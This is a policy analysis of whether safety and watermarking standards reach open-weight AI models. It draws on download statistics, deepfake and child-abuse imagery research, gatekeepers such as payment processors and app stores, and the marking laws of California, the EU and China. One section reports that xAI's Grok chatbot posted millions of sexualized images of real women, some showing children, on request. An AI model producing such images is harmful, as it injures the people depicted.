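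All of OpenRouter's traffic, including requests to open-weight models, runs on companies' servers. These companies have the same control over requests as OpenAI has with ChatGPT, so a rule for hosts could cover this traffic even though the developer has lost control of the weights. OpenRouter's customers could choose from 131 hosting providers by late 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. The rule would therefore have to cover many companies, but far fewer than the number of people running models at home.

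### What download counts can show

Local use leaves almost no trace, so researchers count downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Their cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026.

A download in this count is any request for a model's files. Automated software tests may request the same small model repeatedly, inflating the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. To reduce the noise, Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day and left out rarely downloaded models. This left 2.2 billion downloads of models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. Some of these were still automated. For example, a popular program for running language models downloads a small, outdated model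 during its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

Where people run a model probably depends partly on its size. About three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which many home computers can run. The largest open-weight models need far more memory, so most people have to use them through a host. This would help explain why Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, had by far the most downloads, while DeepSeek's much larger models processed more than twice as many tokens as Qwen's on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. A rule for hosts would probably reach most use of the strongest open-weight language models but miss much of the use of small ones.

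People also increasingly download versions of models prepared by someone other than the original developer. According to Hugging Face (2026), independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39 percent of downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022. Many of these developers compress or fine-tune existing models for others to use. The original developer's promises don't bind them, and a watermark in the original weights would have to survive their changes.

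### Images and video

Longpre and colleagues included image generators, which Lambert and Brand left out. Versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the video generator Wan 2.1 were among the ten most downloaded models uploaded to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), puts combined monthly downloads of the two most popular Stable Diffusion models at 5 million and those of the leading Flux model, from Black Forest Labs, at 1.2 million. These figures don't show how many pictures people made. If each download led to ten pictures, the three models would have produced 62 million a month, and if each led to 1,000, they would have produced 6.2 billion. For comparison, Google marked about 80 billion images and videos in the six months to May 2026, or roughly 13 billion a month.

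The three downloadable models made less than 1 percent of the combined total on the lower assumption and about a third on the higher one. The figures come from different periods and leave out every other generator, so neither result is a real estimate. The invented platform's 10 percent falls between these results, but the download counts are compatible with almost any figure in that range.

### Models that imitate a particular person

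Hawkins and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by counting models made to depict real people. Most of these models were LoRAs, small add-on files that change what a base model draws. Someone with a powerful home computer can make a LoRA of a particular person from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes.

The researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found 34,439, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total between November 2022 and December 2024. Only 2,804 users had uploaded them, including one who uploaded 975. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers labeled 2,083 deepfake models by hand and found that 96 percent depicted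 women.

In the hand-labeled sample, deepfake models received about 12 percent of image model downloads on Civitai and 1 percent on Hugging Face. This is consistent with the idea that only a minority of people who use open-weight models misuse them, though 12 percent is a sizeable minority.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so the study can't show how many pictures each download produced or how many of those were sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy". The share intended for sexual images may well be higher, because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide that purpose. The count also omits models shared privately.

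### Child sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that offenders prefer open-weight models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery and works to remove it, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that open-source systems remain the "tool of choice" for offenders who make it with AI. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 models on a single dark web forum, including some that imitated known victims.

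Users of these forums advised one another against hosted tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the company might identify them. Some forums banned anyone who tried such tools. These users are clearly defectors, since they want to avoid monitoring.

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Reports containing realistic AI imagery rose much less steeply, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026). The 260-fold rise in videos therefore can't be taken as the growth in what offenders made. Open-source video models became much more widely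 available in 2025, which probably contributed to the rise.

The foundation doesn't break down the 8,029 items by generator. Files sometimes contain metadata identifying the software and models used to make them, but offenders can remove it. The "tool of choice" finding draws on analysts' observations of offenders' forums, whose users care a great deal about anonymity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate with a phone app is unlikely to discuss it there. Casper and colleagues reached the same view of offenders' tools, but they cited the foundation's earlier work and the Oxford study, so their statement adds little independent support.

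Even so, the preference is easy to believe, because the forum users had a clear motive to avoid hosted services and the analysts saw them exchanging models. The share of all such imagery that these offenders produce is unknown.

### The Grok images

In early 2026, people on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to put real women in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualized women. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including 23,000 that showed children.

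The sample is so large that chance could shift the 65 percent share behind the 3 million figure by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children implies only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. How the group classified the images is a bigger concern. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group used an AI tool to identify sexualized images and did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. The Times's lower figure also covers only images of women.

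xAI ran Grok as a hosted service and could restrict it whenever it chose, so this episode did not depend on open weights. On 9 January it limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Labeling the images as AI-generated would have done little for the women in them, because the images appeared under Grok's name and viewers already knew where they came from.

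The dark web forums' dislike of Grok wasn't universal either. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts saw an offender share 16 images and claim to have made them with Grok Imagine. Three of the images were illegal under UK law. The analysts couldn't verify that Grok Imagine had made them.

### Nudify apps

Nudify apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. They take little skill to use, and children use them on other children. A UK Safer Internet Centre survey, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, found that 12 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. In Britain, 21 percent of children's reports to a service for removing sexual images of themselves involved altered images, though not all of those were made with AI.

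The foundation's account of these apps doesn't name the models behind them, so it doesn't show whether their harm should be attributed to open-weight or closed models. An app could run a modified open-weight model on a rented server and sell the results through a website. Its pictures would count as open-weight output, but anyone trying to stop them would be dealing with a hosted service that has an operator, customers and often a payment account. Counting harm only by type of model would group this operator with a person running the same model at home, even though a rule could be enforced against the operator and not that person.

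### Four measures of coverage for one harm

Sexual images of real people are the harm with the most usable data. The table gives a rough idea of what a standard would cover if every hosted image service agreed to refuse to make these images without the person's consent.

| Measure | Coverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generators that could adopt it for all their use | about 80% | 40 of the 50 generators in the marking study by Rijsbosch and colleagues weren't on Hugging Face |
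| Generators that enforce it | unknown | Grok's record shows that a service's control over its model doesn't guarantee adequate safeguards |
| Share of all AI pictures | 68% to over 99% | Google's output compared with three downloadable models, at 1,000 or ten pictures per download |
| Share of harm | 13% to 93% | Grok's sexualized images compared with Civitai's celebrity models, at 100 or one sexual picture per download |

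The last row uses the average download rate for the celebrity models, about 19,000 a day, which gives about 210,000 downloads in 11 days. At one sexual picture per download, the standard would cover 93 percent of the combined total of those 210,000 pictures and Grok's 3 million. At 100 pictures per download, it would cover only 13 percent. The two sources would be equal at about 14 pictures per download, which is plausible for someone who has made the effort to set up a model.

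This comparison has several weaknesses. It uses Grok's worst known days, and hosted services may produce far fewer such images in an ordinary 11-day period. Some of Grok's 3 million pictures showed invented people, and many downloads of celebrity models may never have led to a sexual picture. The comparison leaves out nudify apps and private models. It counts every image equally, although a picture posted publicly on X may do a different kind of harm from one kept on somebody's computer.

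The range is still informative because it includes values above and below the content share. Defectors with downloaded models could be responsible for most of this harm or a small part of it. To find out which, researchers would need more than better download counts. They would need to know how many pictures people make per download, perhaps from a survey of users, or to trace a sample of images reported by victims to the tools that made them.

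### Whether a few defectors do most of the harm

For child sexual abuse imagery, the evidence mostly supports the claim that defectors account for a small share of use but much of the harm. Offenders choose local models to escape monitoring, while most people who download image models have other reasons. The claim is doubtful for sexual images of adults. Ordinary users generated Grok's images with a popular hosted product, and the company hosting it could have prevented many of them without cooperation from open-weight users.

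The claim is also wrong if "few in volume" refers to everyone who uses open-weight models. Open-weight models process most of the tokens on two routing services, where the typical user is a developer who wants a cheap model. Counting all these users as defectors would greatly exaggerate how much use a standard cannot reach.

The token shares, download counts and abuse reports don't show whether political deepfakes and fraud come mostly from open-weight or hosted models, because none of them links a deceptive picture or video to its generator. That link is difficult to make unless the file still has its generator's mark, and most marks come from hosted services. A study that relied on marks would therefore identify mostly hosted generators and leave the source of unmarked files unknown.

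Fraudsters may depend less on open-weight models than people who make abuse imagery do. A hosted service can recognize and refuse a request for a sexual picture of a child, but a request for a photograph of a dented car looks harmless, even if the user plans to use it in a false insurance claim. The user can then take a screenshot of the image to remove the metadata that identifies it as AI-generated. If many fraudsters do this, the invented platform's figure of 90 percent is too high for this kind of fraud, and marks that survive a screenshot would help more than new restrictions on open weights.

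## Rules and refusals at the points of distribution

Someone who runs an image model at home first has to download it from somewhere, and a fake photograph usually has to appear on a platform before it can fool anyone. A nudify app also needs a server, an app store listing and a way to take payments. The companies that provide these services can refuse to deal with people who misuse a model, even though they didn't make it.

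| Company | What it can detect | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Site that hosts weights | The files, their descriptions and example pictures; it could also run a model and check the output for marks | To host the model, or to give it to unregistered users |
| Cloud provider | Who the customer is and what complaints say; also each request, if the provider runs the model itself | To rent out servers, or to answer particular requests |
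| App store | The app, its advertising and how it behaves when reviewers try it | To list the app |
| Payment processor | What a business says it sells and what its public pages show | To handle its payments |
| Social platform | The uploaded file, any marks in it and traces of AI generation | To publish or recommend the post, or to show it without a label |

Only the social platform is likely to see a picture that somebody made at home, and only if that person posts it. The other companies have to judge the model, the app or the business instead.

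### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai, where the Oxford researchers counted 34,439 models of celebrities, banned several kinds of extreme sexual content in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Its card processor dropped it in May anyway, unwilling to support a site with AI-generated sexual material, even if it was legal. Civitai stayed open and turned to other forms of payment, including cryptocurrency.

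The same month, Civitai removed all models made to depict real people. It said the specialist payment companies it was negotiating with required this, and it also cited new deepfake laws. Civitai had long banned sexual images of real people but hosted thousands of models that could produce them. The payment companies got those models removed within weeks, without having to identify anyone who had misused one.

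Pressure from card processors works only on sites that need to take payments. It wouldn't work on the dark web forum where the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 models for making abuse imagery, because the forum has no card processor.

### Removed models that came back

Many of the models Civitai removed soon reappeared on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them, the news site 404 Media reported in July 2025. That is about a seventh of the Oxford count of celebrity models, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same models.

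Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, but a reviewer can't easily tell what a file of weights is for. On Civitai, the page for a model of a celebrity usually had the celebrity's name and sample pictures. If someone uploaded the same file under a meaningless name with no description, the host would have to run the model to find out whom it depicts.

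Hugging Face can act quickly when it knows what a model does. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. People who already had the file could still share it elsewhere.

A popular model can return after its original publisher takes it down. Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, and other users uploaded a replacement. Versions of that model were still among the most downloaded the following year.

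Removal can still help, because a teenager looking for a model of a classmate or a singer may give up when the obvious site no longer has one. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare downloads of the same models before and after the ban, including downloads from the new locations. Counting the files that reappeared isn't enough, because a copy that nobody can find does little harm.

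### App stores and the suppliers of nudify sites

Nudify services are more exposed than home users because they need customers to find them. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI marking, links their spread to open-source models that made the technology cheaper and easier to use. It cites a lawsuit's figure of more than 200 million visits to such sites in the first half of 2024.

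In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28 of them and Google suspended several, but only after outsiders gave them a list. Both companies already had rules against such apps, so the apps had got through review or changed afterwards.

Apple and Google were more cautious with a large company. That same month, three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok until X dealt with the sexualized images described earlier, but both apps stayed in the stores. Removing X would have cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the images, so it was a much harder decision than removing an app whose only purpose is abuse.

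Many of these services also rely on cloud and internet companies. Indicator examined 85 nudify websites in 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in system worked on 54. A few companies could therefore disrupt most of these sites at once, although an operator can move to another supplier. A cloud company that only rents out a server may not know which model is running on it, but it can check the customer's public website, which usually advertises what the service does.

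### California's rule for sites that host models

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will make one kind of refusal compulsory from 1 January 2027. A site that lets Californians download model weights or source code, whether or not it charges, "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures".

The disclosures are hidden marks in images, video and audio. They must include the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation, and a unique identifier. The law requires them as far as technically feasible, and they must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the law doesn't name C2PA, and a manifest alone may not be enough because people can remove it. Text doesn't need a mark, so models that produce only text are unaffected.

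A host breaks the rule only if it acts "knowingly", and the law doesn't require hosts to test the models they offer. But anyone could run a popular model, find no mark and send the result to the host, which could then hardly claim not to know. Rijsbosch and colleagues have already done the testing for five popular models on Hugging Face.

A file of weights alone may not comply with the rule, because separate software usually does the marking. If a download includes software that adds a durable watermark by default, a host could argue that the system complies even though the user can delete that step, but a court might disagree. It is also unclear whether a LoRA, which can't generate anything without a base model, is a "GenAI system". If it isn't, the rule would miss most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found.

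The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, large platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, but that clause doesn't include hosts. A host might owe $5,000 for each model or for each download, which could add up to much more.

Despite these gaps, the rule could change defaults for many people. A cautious host could require every image model to come with working marking software. Hobbyists who run the software as supplied would then mark their pictures.

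### California's rule for large platforms

From the same date, large platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. A platform must show users whether the data identify a file as AI-made or as a camera recording, and let them inspect the details. To the extent technically feasible, it must not knowingly strip the data.

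The rule covers social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. It should prevent many of the failures in Indicator's tests. A platform that knows its compression software deletes manifests would have to change the software if it can.

Platforms don't have to act on marks that don't follow a widely adopted specification, so a new kind of watermark could have gone unread even if its developer obeyed the law. SB 1000, another law signed that day, closes much of this gap by requiring developers' marks to follow or be compatible with widely recognized industry standards.

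The platform rule doesn't penalize a missing mark, so an unmarked fake can appear exactly as it does now. Starting in 2028, the law will also require new phone and camera models sold in California to mark their recordings by default, as far as is feasible. That could make an unmarked photograph unusual enough to be suspicious, but only after people have replaced most of their current devices.

### The 96-hour duty and open licences

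The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) originally made developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users require by contract that licensees keep the system's ability to add hidden marks. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

If a developer learns on Monday morning that a small company has removed the watermarking step from the image model it licensed, the developer has until Friday morning to revoke the licence. It can meet that deadline when the two companies have signed a contract and it can switch off access to a hosted model.

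Anyone can accept an open licence, and the developer usually doesn't know who has. Apache 2.0, the licence for Black Forest Labs' smaller [klein] models, grants copyright permissions that are irrevocable as long as users follow its terms. Those terms allow modification and don't require users to keep a watermark. A developer covered by the California rule could not add the required condition to Apache 2.0 without making it a different licence. Even then, the new condition would not bind people who had already received the model under the old terms.

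The revocation duty lasted 59 days. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000 replaced it on 30 September. CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026) gives the new procedure:

1. The developer tells licensees about their legal obligations when it provides the licence.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorization or send a notice.
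3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, including any copies, and to report which it did.
4. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports doing neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

This suits open licences much better. A developer can send a notice without revoking anything. The licensee's duty to repair the system comes from the law, so it doesn't matter that Apache 2.0 doesn't mention watermarks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that developers don't have to monitor their licensees. The procedure can therefore reach a company that sells an app under its own name, but probably not an anonymous person with a copy on a home computer.

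The industry group TechNet still thought the June version of the bill left too much of the policing to developers. It wanted the bill to make licensees directly responsible and to exempt developers that sell to other businesses and can't control what those customers produce.

SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold. Anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California must now mark its images, video and audio, and must offer a free checking tool or direct users to someone else's. On a plain reading, this includes a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model and publishes the result. The state is unlikely to pursue many hobbyists, but hosts can no longer assume that small developers' models are exempt from the marking rule.

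At the same time, California stopped requiring developers to offer users a visible label. The bill's author argued that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic, which is the side effect Pawelczyk and colleagues measured. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to learn where a picture came from. Both points are sound. From January, platforms, rather than developers, will have to display the information, which could produce the same side effect on a much larger scale.

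### What the EU requires, and from when

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, to make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that these duties have applied directly since 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave some providers more time. A generative system already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking its output, while one launched on or after 2 August had to comply at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus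 final green light* (2026).

The extra four months applied only to marking by providers. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says that people who publish deepfakes professionally had to label them from August, even if they used an older system. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that content in circulation before then needs no mark. The deadline for older systems passed so recently that nobody has measured how many comply.

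#### Open-source systems under the Act

The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from many of its rules, but under Article 2(12) the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 50. An open-source image generator offered in the EU therefore has to mark its output, just as a commercial one does.

The harder problem is deciding who the provider is. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, alongside others such as a user interface, and the marking duty applies to systems. A developer that publishes only weights may have released a model but not a system. If a start-up builds an image app with those weights, it is the system's provider and must add the mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that such apps often left out marks, so the duty would fall on a group poorly prepared for it.

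The Act's rules for deployers don't apply to people using AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Under a draft of the Commission's guidelines, publishing a deepfake, such as a fake video of a mayor, generally falls outside this exemption. Someone who made the same video but kept it on their laptop would not have to label it.

The amending law also bans AI systems that make nude images of real people without consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes the ban as covering systems that remove clothing from existing photographs, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 December 2026. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover banned practices either.

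#### The code of practice

The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), it generally requires providers to use several layers of marking, so that if one is lost, another can survive. Companies that break the law itself can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whether or not they have signed the code. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for compliance, which would give it influence over companies that never sign.

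The code and California's law also reinforce each other. In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group behind the code's marking rules say those rules align with California's act. A developer can probably build one marking system for both places, and leaving it on everywhere may be cheaper than switching it off elsewhere.

### China's rules for unmarked content

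China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than the Californian and European rules because platforms also have to deal with files that have no mark. AI services must add hidden labels to a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible labels too. When someone uploads a file, the platform checks the metadata and chooses between three kinds of notice:

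- If the metadata identify the file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If they don't, but the user declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there are no such metadata and no declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated.

App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labeling arrangements. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels, or providing tools to do so. A service may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

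The "suspected" label can reach pictures from open-weight models, which the other two sets of rules mostly can't. How many real photographs it mislabels depends on the detector. Suppose the invented platform receives a million real photographs a month besides its 100,000 AI pictures, and its detector catches 80 percent of unmarked AI pictures but wrongly flags 1 percent of real ones, or 10,000 a month. It would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 pictures from downloaded models, including 144 of the 180 frauds. Counting the 20 marked frauds, the platform would label 164 of 200, raising harm coverage from 10 to 82 percent.

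It would also flag 10,000 real photographs, so more than half of its "suspected" labels would be wrong. People might soon ignore the labels, consistent with Trammell's argument about false alarms. The calculation also overstates the detector's performance, because fraudsters can test their pictures against it and post only those that pass. Labeling a photograph is still milder than removing it, and the photographer can dispute the label.

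### What stays out of reach

Rules at the points of distribution don't affect copies people already have. Users downloaded Civitai's celebrity models millions of times before the ban. Those files still work, and better marking rules won't add a watermark to them.

These rules also don't reach most private use. A platform can act when someone posts a picture, but not when someone makes sexual images of a neighbour and keeps them or shows them to a few friends on a phone. Encrypted messages are also hard to check. Most fraudsters have to send their pictures to somebody, but they may send them directly to an insurer or a single victim without using a large public platform.

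Hosts in other countries can also decline to comply. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom because it considered the Online Safety Act too burdensome. A small site could likewise block Californians to avoid the state's host rule, and they could get around the block with a VPN. If a host simply ignored the rule, California would find it harder to enforce the rule against that host than against Hugging Face, which has an office and corporate customers in the United States.

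Even so, regulators can influence some foreign developers through the sites that host their models. If a developer in China uploads an image model to Hugging Face, California can require Hugging Face to refuse the model unless it marks the images it generates, even though the state has no power over the developer. The developer can still publish the file on its own site, but it would lose the audience and tools that made Hugging Face attractive.

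### Whether the standards are still voluntary

There is a good case that much of this remains voluntary. No law made Civitai's card processor drop it, and Civitai could have kept its models of real people if it had accepted losing those payment partners. Industry also wrote the main technical standards. California's law defers to "widely adopted specifications" without choosing one, and a company in the EU can reject the code and instead prove that its own method works. Above all, the people most likely to defect can still choose whether to comply, because someone running a model at home faces no inspection and loses nothing by leaving out the mark, whatever the law requires of companies.

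The opposing case is that businesses have little real choice about following private rules. An online shop that can't take cards loses most of its customers, and a handful of companies control access to card payments. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search after pressure from payment processors, although many of the games were legal. No court had ruled on the games, and their creators had no vote on the processors' rules. Being refused service by a processor can hurt these businesses more than a fine. The EU code is also optional only in a limited sense, because a company that declines to sign must still mark its output and faces the same penalties for failing to do so.

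For large companies the second case is stronger, at least since August 2026. OpenAI's decision to mark images in 2024 was voluntary, even if it expected regulation. If Instagram starts reading every valid manifest in January 2027, that will mostly show that a legal duty works. The Civitai case falls in between, because it is evidence of what gatekeepers can achieve without a law but doesn't show that model hosts will give up popular content on their own.

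Researchers could separate the effect of marking laws from voluntary adoption by testing the same services in places with and without such a law. If a company could easily switch its marks off outside the EU and California but kept them on, that would be good evidence of voluntary adoption.

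## Safety frameworks and commitments

A site that hosts an image model can run it and check for the mark that California's law requires. Safety testing leaves no such mark in a model's output. A chatbot's answer to a chemistry question doesn't show whether the developer checked beforehand if the model could help make a weapon, or what the developer would have done if it could. Developers describe these things in their safety frameworks, and a receiver has to judge the company instead of each answer.

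### How a framework works

A typical framework starts from a harm, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a model's help. The developer decides which abilities would make that harm much more likely and sets a threshold for them. Before release, staff or outside testers try hard to draw those abilities out of the model, because a weak test can miss what a determined user would find. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add protections, such as filters on requests and tighter security around the weights, or hold the model back. An open-weight developer has to get this decision right before release, because it can't recall the weights afterward.

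### Who could refuse an untested model

Chrome can warn about a site without HTTPS because it checks every connection automatically. No company stands between all AI models and their users, but several kinds of businesses could refuse a model whose developer hasn't shown that it is safe.

Cloud providers have the most influence over large open-weight models, which few people can run at home. A provider could ask for test results before offering a model and add its own filters. But more than a hundred companies host models through OpenRouter alone, so a developer that one provider turned away could probably find another.

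Business buyers could also ask for test results, though refusing untested models might cost them a lot. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Buyers also need a way to compare models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, on which open-weight models did worst. If large customers relied on such a tracker, developers would have a commercial reason to improve.

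Insurers could charge more to cover a business that uses an untested model. But they normally set premiums from past losses, and the worst harms that safety frameworks address have not happened yet.

Governments buy enough software to influence its standards, and a US order on DMARC, an email authentication standard, changed federal agencies' email within a year. But a government can also press for fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

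### The Seoul commitments and the EU code

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in early 2025.

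Twelve companies have published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. That is 60 percent of the signers. Coverage is much worse among developers known for open weights. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no framework for 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu (now Z.ai), all signers that release open-weight models. A company can release weights and still have a framework, as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia do.

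Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they were among 17 companies that signed a set of Chinese commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* compares the two sets. A Chinese developer absent from the Seoul list may therefore still have made commitments elsewhere.

The EU has a separate code for general-purpose models, with a chapter on the safety of the most advanced ones. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). None of the big Chinese developers is on the list.

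*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that developers who signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In the threshold model's terms, regulators have attached a small penalty to not signing, which Meta evidently decided it could accept.

The table compares the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. The last four are known mainly for open-weight models.

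| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Published its own framework | EU code | Grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not listed | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not listed | D− |
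| DeepSeek | No | No | Not listed | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not a full one | Signed | F |

Across all subjects, the four open-weight developers averaged 0.64 out of 4.3, and the other five developers averaged 1.78. The seven expert graders relied mostly on public documents, so the grades partly reflect how much each developer discloses. Of the four, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Z.ai also helped write Concordia AI's general framework for open-weight models, but the institute found no published framework for Z.ai's own models in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

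### Whether signers kept their promises

Publishing a framework is a real step, but outsiders also need to know what the company does when a model fails. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that implementation could be mixed. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in other dangerous industries, and even the best met well under half of the paper's criteria.

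*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the Future of Life Institute's previous grades in December 2025 and reported the same weakness as the main finding. The July 2026 index describes specific gaps. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the approval of top executives. At xAI, no procedure connects a breached threshold to the decision to deploy, so the thresholds are not binding.

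The most important change is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

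Companies have some reason not to pause alone, since a developer that does so loses customers to its rivals and may not make the world much safer. But every company can reason the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each endorsed the option of a pause if rivals in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. None has promised to go first, and there is no gatekeeper to make them act together.

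### What happened with Responsible Care

The chemical industry made similar promises after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The main US trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a code covering pollution and plant safety. At first, the code had no outside inspections and no explicit penalty for members that ignored it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared emissions from factories owned by members and nonmembers of a voluntary industry programme, allowing for size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the code's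 reputation without following it.

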